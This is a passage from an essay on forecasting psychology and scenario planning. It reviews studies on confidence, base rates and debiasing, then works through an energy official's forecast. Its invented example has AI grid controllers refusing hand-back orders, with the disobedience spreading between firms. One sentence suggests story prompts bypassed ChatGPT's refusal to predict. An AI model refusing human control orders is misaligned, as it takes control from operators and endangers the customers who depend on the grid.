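
Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, seemed to find the opposite. They gave 186 people zero, one or two scenarios, then asked them to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

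Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Schoemaker had no comparison group, so his students may have widened their ranges simply because he asked them twice. They also knew more about their subjects. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed that across studies, confidence tended to rise when researchers supplied the scenarios and to fall when people wrote their own. Reading a polished account may make people feel better informed, while having to invent three futures may show them how little they know about which one will happen.

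The two experiments may not conflict, because the width of a forecaster's range and how confident she feels are separate measures. A forecaster who widens her estimate from "5 to 10 blackouts" to "2 to 20" has admitted more uncertainty, but she may feel more confident because the wider range is more likely to be right. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people's forecasts were, but a second, conflicting scenario did not lower their confidence.

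Phadnis and colleagues studied workshops where American transport agencies invited executives, planners and academics to judge real investments, such as railway lines and ports, for the next 30 years. The experts recommended for or against each investment and rated their confidence, then did both again after a day of working with several scenarios. In the workshop at an ocean port, almost 70% of the 285 judgements changed, but average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814, where 1 is certainty.

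Each expert began the day with one randomly assigned scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group considered it useful in that scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if their group considered it wasteful. Because the scenarios were assigned at random, the one an expert received was no evidence about which future was coming. The experts may have learned something about what the investments could do, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the change came from talking to colleagues. But if an agency used only one scenario, its choice of scenario would partly determine what its experts recommended.

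### More futures than can happen

Another problem is that when people judge the probability of each future separately, the probabilities can add up to more than one. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports exercises in which experts imagined many possible futures, such as Canada with and without Quebec. Only one of the futures could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts thought about each future in detail, their totals rose well above one, which is consistent with the unpacking effect.

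The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes are good at seeing how something might happen, and in this exercise they found too many outcomes plausible.

Tetlock's result and Schoemaker's could come from the same bias. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that next year's longest blackout will last between 6 and 15 hours. She then reads vivid accounts of a 2-hour blackout and a 40-hour one, and both begin to seem more likely. If a colleague asks for her range again, she will widen it, which probably helps because her first range was likely too narrow. If he instead asks how likely each blackout is, she will overestimate both, and her probabilities may add up to more than 100%.

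A forecaster can prevent the second error by dividing up all the possibilities before she starts. In a dissertation, Haran tested a method in which people see the whole range of possible values divided into intervals and give each interval a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. Political futures are harder to divide up than numbers, but a forecaster can at least include "none of these" at the end of her list.

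### Do the forecasts become more accurate?

Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 81 students to describe how they would finish a school assignment. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The realistic accounts were much like the best cases and mentioned half a problem on average, compared with nearly six in the worst cases. Everyone then predicted when they would actually finish. The students who had written a worst case were no more cautious than the others. No student expected to miss the deadline, but 20% of those the researchers could follow up did.

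The worst-case scenarios may have been too far-fetched, since the students and outside judges both rated them as less plausible. But in a later experiment, even plausible pessimistic scenarios had little effect on people's predictions about their own work, though people did take them into account in predicting when someone else would finish. An AI company that wants to learn from a story about losing control of its own model should probably ask outsiders to read it.

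*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment in which stories made forecasts worse. Sixty-eight business students received charts of weekly demand for six products. The figures were randomly generated around a steady average of 125, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic account of each product's prospects, in mild or strong versions.

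On average, the students' forecasts missed by 17 units without the accounts, 24 with the mild ones and 23 with the strong ones. Ordinary forecasting software missed by 11. The students seemed to favour whichever account agreed with the latest week's sales and to discount the other, so a random rise that week looked to them like the start of a success. The accounts couldn't have helped, because demand was random, so the experiment doesn't show what an informative scenario would do. But forecasters often can't tell beforehand whether a scenario is informative.

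Seeing a second scenario can even distort forecasts for the first. In two experiments on product demand and a share index, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that people made more extreme forecasts for a given scenario if they had also seen its opposite, even though imagining a boom doesn't change what would happen in a slump.

### Storylines without probabilities

In *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised energy and climate researchers for relying on scenarios. These researchers often wrote detailed storylines about the coming decades, usually without probabilities, to show how uncertain the future was. Morgan and Keith argued that the storylines were more likely to make people overconfident. The more detail a storyline has, the more probable it seems, and the harder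 it is to imagine other ways of reaching the same result.

A storyline might reach low emissions through a strict global treaty and hundreds of nuclear power stations. A reader who thinks the treaty is hopeless may dismiss low emissions altogether, mistaking the probability of this storyline for the probability of its outcome. But cheap solar panels could achieve low emissions without a treaty. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to estimate the probabilities of outcomes instead, with projections designed for particular decisions.

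Climate scientists have since defended a different kind of storyline. In *Storylines* (2018), Theodore Shepherd and colleagues used the word for a physically consistent sequence of events, and deliberately gave it no probability. They argued that people understand events more easily than probabilities. Researchers might take a past storm and calculate how much rain the same winds would bring in a warmer climate. Planners can also start from a weak point, such as a hospital on low ground, and work backwards to the weather that would flood it.

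Morgan and Keith's objection mostly doesn't apply to this kind of storyline, because it estimates only the damage a storm would do, not how likely the storm is. The expected damage is the chance of the storm multiplied by the damage it would do. If the storm would cost a town £500 million and a £20 million wall would prevent this loss, the wall is worth building if the chance of such a storm during the wall's lifetime is above 4%. The town can use the storyline to calculate this threshold, but someone still has to judge whether the true chance is above it.

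Physics also limits what can happen in a climate storyline, since a storm can't drop more rain than the air could supply. Nothing comparable stops someone writing an AI scenario from having a president make whatever choice suits the plot, so readers shouldn't treat the two as the same kind of "what if".

### Finding forgotten causes

Even people who know a business well overlook causes that nobody mentions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which managers in the hospitality industry estimated how likely various causes of a problem were. When researchers removed six of the 12 causes from the list, the probability of those six should have moved to "all other", but very little of it did. A scenario can remind readers of a forgotten cause, although they may then give it too much weight.

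Scenarios can also reveal weaknesses that matter regardless of how likely the scenario is. In 2001 an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that state and federal authorities would come into conflict and that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, which would matter in a natural epidemic too. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper about scenarios for military AI, uses Dark Winter as an example of "possibilistic" thinking, which considers impacts and sets probabilities aside.

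Montgomery and Nelson also give an example of the harm this can do. They cite a claim that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, an American defence research institute, assumed a surprise attack in 1960, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one encouraged the armed forces to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. Possibilistic thinking therefore still involves probabilities, because planners who write nine out of ten scenarios about one danger give it a high weight without having to defend that weight.

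To keep scenarios useful, Montgomery and Nelson recommend changing as little as possible about existing technology and institutions. This rules out a lot of nonsense but may also rule out real surprises. A writer who strictly followed this advice in 2020 would probably not have described hundreds of AI agents working together to break into a company.

The instruction to be "plausible" may have the same drawback. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people to give extreme values for outcomes such as British deaths from coronavirus. People gave similar values when asked for "probable" or "plausible" extremes, and more extreme values when asked for "surprising" ones. Changing one word is an easy way to get people to consider a wider range of outcomes, though the values they give aren't necessarily accurate.

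### Asking what happens next

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should test it by trying to write a plausible story in which the plan makes things better. At each stage, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story has an obvious reason to behave differently. This can expose gaps in the plan. Plans to beat China to artificial general intelligence, for example, often leave out what the winner should do during the year before China catches up.

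The team found a fault in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that neither could check whether the other had paused, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and also changed its current policy priorities.

Showing that a plan works in a scenario proves little, because an author who controls all the characters can usually make it succeed. AI Futures Project calls a plausible success story a minimum standard, like the blueprint a construction firm has to submit with its bid. A plan's failure in a scenario can also reflect the story's assumptions more than the plan's flaws. The team argued that holding AI companies liable for harm would hardly help in the race that AI 2027 describes, but accepted that someone who mainly fears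 people misusing AI could reasonably disagree. Testing a policy therefore requires several scenarios, preferably including one by someone who dislikes the policy.

On the AI Futures Project blog, one reader objected that political leaders often ignore their countries' interests, so a test based on incentives would mislead. The reply was that a plan can rely on a leader acting irrationally if there is good reason to think he will. Another reader pointed out that scenarios tend to assume somebody has the authority to order a pause, when getting that authority may be the hardest part.

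The team thought the biggest risk was anchoring (becoming too attached to one scenario), so it recommended policies that would work in many plausible futures.

Some evidence suggests that scenarios push people towards such policies. In the third workshop run by Phadnis and colleagues, 27 experts chose strategies for investing in transport. After the exercise, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed the money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. Support for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but those with scenarios chose strategies that performed well across a range of futures. However, flexibility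 has drawbacks, and neither experiment could show that the flexible choices turned out better.

### Starting from what usually happens

The students with assignments could have considered how late they had finished previous ones. In an earlier experiment that Newby-Clark and colleagues describe, students said when they would finish if the task went like similar ones in the past, then described how that could happen. Their predictions became less optimistic and more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues pointed out that either the past record or the new story could have caused the improvement. But pessimistic stories alone had no effect in their own experiments, which suggests that the record was responsible.

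Before using a base rate for an unprecedented danger, a forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable. To estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity, she could count new technologies, none of which has done so, and get a very low starting point. She could also count species that met a more capable competitor, many of which did badly, and get a high one. Her choice may depend on a story she already believes. Base rates are more useful for the ordinary parts of a scenario, such as how long a law takes to pass or how often companies release software late.

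### Arguing against the favourite

People tend to look only for reasons that support their view. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list reasons for and against each possible answer to a question before choosing one. This reduced overconfidence in their first experiment but not in their second. In the second, listing reasons against an answer affected confidence more than listing reasons for it.

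Knowing that another side exists isn't enough to correct a judgement based on one side's arguments. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave some people one side's arguments in a legal dispute and others both sides' arguments. Those who saw one side were more confident in their predictions of how a jury would divide, but generally less accurate.

Asking people to be fair may not reduce their bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People told to be as unbiased as possible still favoured the study they agreed with. The bias largely disappeared when people were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

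The students forecasting product demand had a cheerful scenario to go with the gloomy one, and they did worse. A reader can get carried away by a rival story too. It is more useful to give her a reason against the first story, such as "the regulator would have to approve the update", because it identifies a step that may fail and that she can check.

### Counting and training

Asking about frequencies often reduces the conjunction fallacy, and it also helps people revise a probability when they receive new evidence. In a 2017 review of experiments on such revisions, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people reached the right answer when the problem used probabilities and about 24% when it used counts, so most people still got it wrong. Counting also adds no facts. Someone who says that three of 1,000 imagined futures end in disaster is guessing just as much as if she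 had said 0.3%.

Some of the best evidence for any remedy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others on the winning team reported the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). Volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics, and the team scored them against what happened.

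In the first year the team randomly assigned volunteers to a short course on probability, one on scenarios, or no training. The probability course taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to consider more possible futures while keeping the probabilities from adding up to more than one. Both groups forecast better than the untrained volunteers, and the probability course helped more. Over four years of the tournament, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11%, according to a 2016 study by Welton Chang and colleagues.

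An improvement of 10% would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is useful but won't make a poor forecaster great. The questions also had answers within months or about a year. Nobody knows whether the same hour of training improves forecasts about the end of the century.

### Turning a plot into dated questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends that governments combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. It is difficult to choose projections that are relevant to a scenario's ending. AI 2027's revenue forecast, for example, was not relevant to its ending.

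In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method for choosing better forecasting questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds about the risk from AI, and turned their responses into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their probability of human extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

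"Informative" here means that the eight expected to change their minds, so the result depends on their beliefs about which events matter and does not show that they would change their minds in the right direction. But under this method, people who disagree about a distant catastrophe have to say what they expect to see sooner, which makes it harder for them to reinterpret events afterwards.

### Do language models predict better by telling stories?

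Van Pham and Scott Cunningham found a case in which storytelling seemed to improve forecasts. In a 2024 paper originally called *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*, they asked versions of ChatGPT with training data ending in September 2021 about events in 2022. They either asked directly for a prediction or asked for a story set after the event, such as one about a family watching the Academy Awards or the head of the US central bank giving a speech on the past year's inflation. GPT-4 named the winners of the main acting awards much more reliably in stories than in direct answers, but this was not true for best picture.

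The stories may only have bypassed ChatGPT's tendency to refuse to make predictions. If so, they revealed a forecast the model could already make, rather than improving it. The test also covered few events. Developers sometimes update a model with newer material after its stated cut-off date, so ChatGPT may already have had information about the outcomes.

Larger tests have been less encouraging. Janna Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting* (2025) found that models predicted less accurately on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus when they answered through a fictional story than when they answered directly. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Tetlock and Mellers tried 38 prompts on four models. Most prompts made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, and telling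 the models to use Bayesian reasoning made them clearly worse. There is therefore little reason to ask a model for a story if the aim is a probability, although the models tested are already old and the results may not hold for current ones.

### One scenario, worked through

Here is a short scenario with invented figures:

> It is January 2030, and two firms supply the AI controllers for all 20 electricity grids in a region. One firm rushes out an update, and its controllers stop obeying orders to hand back control. The rival firm's controllers, which learn from the same operating records, then begin to disobey these orders too. By morning 1.5 million customers have no power.

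An energy official reads this at the end of 2026. It alarms her, and she wants to know how much to worry.

She first separates the ending from the plot. She asks whether a fault involving an AI controller will cut off more than a million of the region's customers before 1 January 2031, and leaves out the two firms, the rushed update and the month.

Next she looks for a base rate. Similar controllers elsewhere have caused two large blackouts in 400 grid-years. Her region will have 20 grids for four years, or 80 grid-years, so she would expect 0.4 large blackouts. Among all recorded large blackouts, about one in ten cut off more than a million people. That gives 0.04 expected blackouts of this size, or a chance of about 4%. Because she has only two cases, she considers anything from about 0.5% to 13% defensible.

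She goes back to the story only now, to look for causes she might have missed. She asks both firms whether a fault could spread from one to the other. The idea about operating records turns out to be far-fetched, but she learns that both firms buy their hand-back software from the same supplier. A single mistake could therefore affect all 20 grids, so she doubles her estimate to 8%. The doubling is a judgement, and she writes down her reason for it.

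She then asks a colleague with no stake in the controllers why the blackout might not happen. He tells her about a new rule that requires firms to try every update on one grid for a month before installing it elsewhere. This would stop many shared faults, though not an attack by hackers or a fault that appears only in very cold weather. She lowers her estimate to 5%.

To estimate how much of the blackout's probability comes from the scenario, she imagines 1,000 futures. The blackout happens in 50 of them. She thinks controllers disobey orders in ten of those 50, and that the disobedience spreads through shared records in only one of the ten. So she puts the chance of a blackout at 5% and the chance of the whole scenario at about 0.1%.

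She also checks that her probabilities add up. Her first answers are 75% for no large blackout caused by a controller, 30% for at least one but none affecting more than a million customers, and 5% for at least one affecting more than a million, which total 110%. The base rate of 0.4 large blackouts implies a 67% chance of none, and the new rule should raise that a little, so she settles on 70%, 25% and 5%.

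Then she writes a question she can check sooner: before 1 July 2028, will the regulator record a controller disobeying a valid hand-back order on a working grid? She puts the chance of a "yes" at 60% if the big blackout is coming and 20% if it is not. A "yes" would raise her estimate for the blackout from 5% to about 14%, and a "no" would lower it to about 2.6%. She records both figures now, before she knows the answer.

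Finally, she uses the scenario to test her minister's proposal for a cut-off switch on every controller. She asks what would happen after operators threw the switch, and realises they would have to run the grid by hand, which most of them have never done. The switch is little use without regular drills. A ban on sharing operating records, the remedy the story suggests most strongly, would help in only one of her 50 bad futures. Drills, and heated shelters for people who lose power in winter, would help in most of them.
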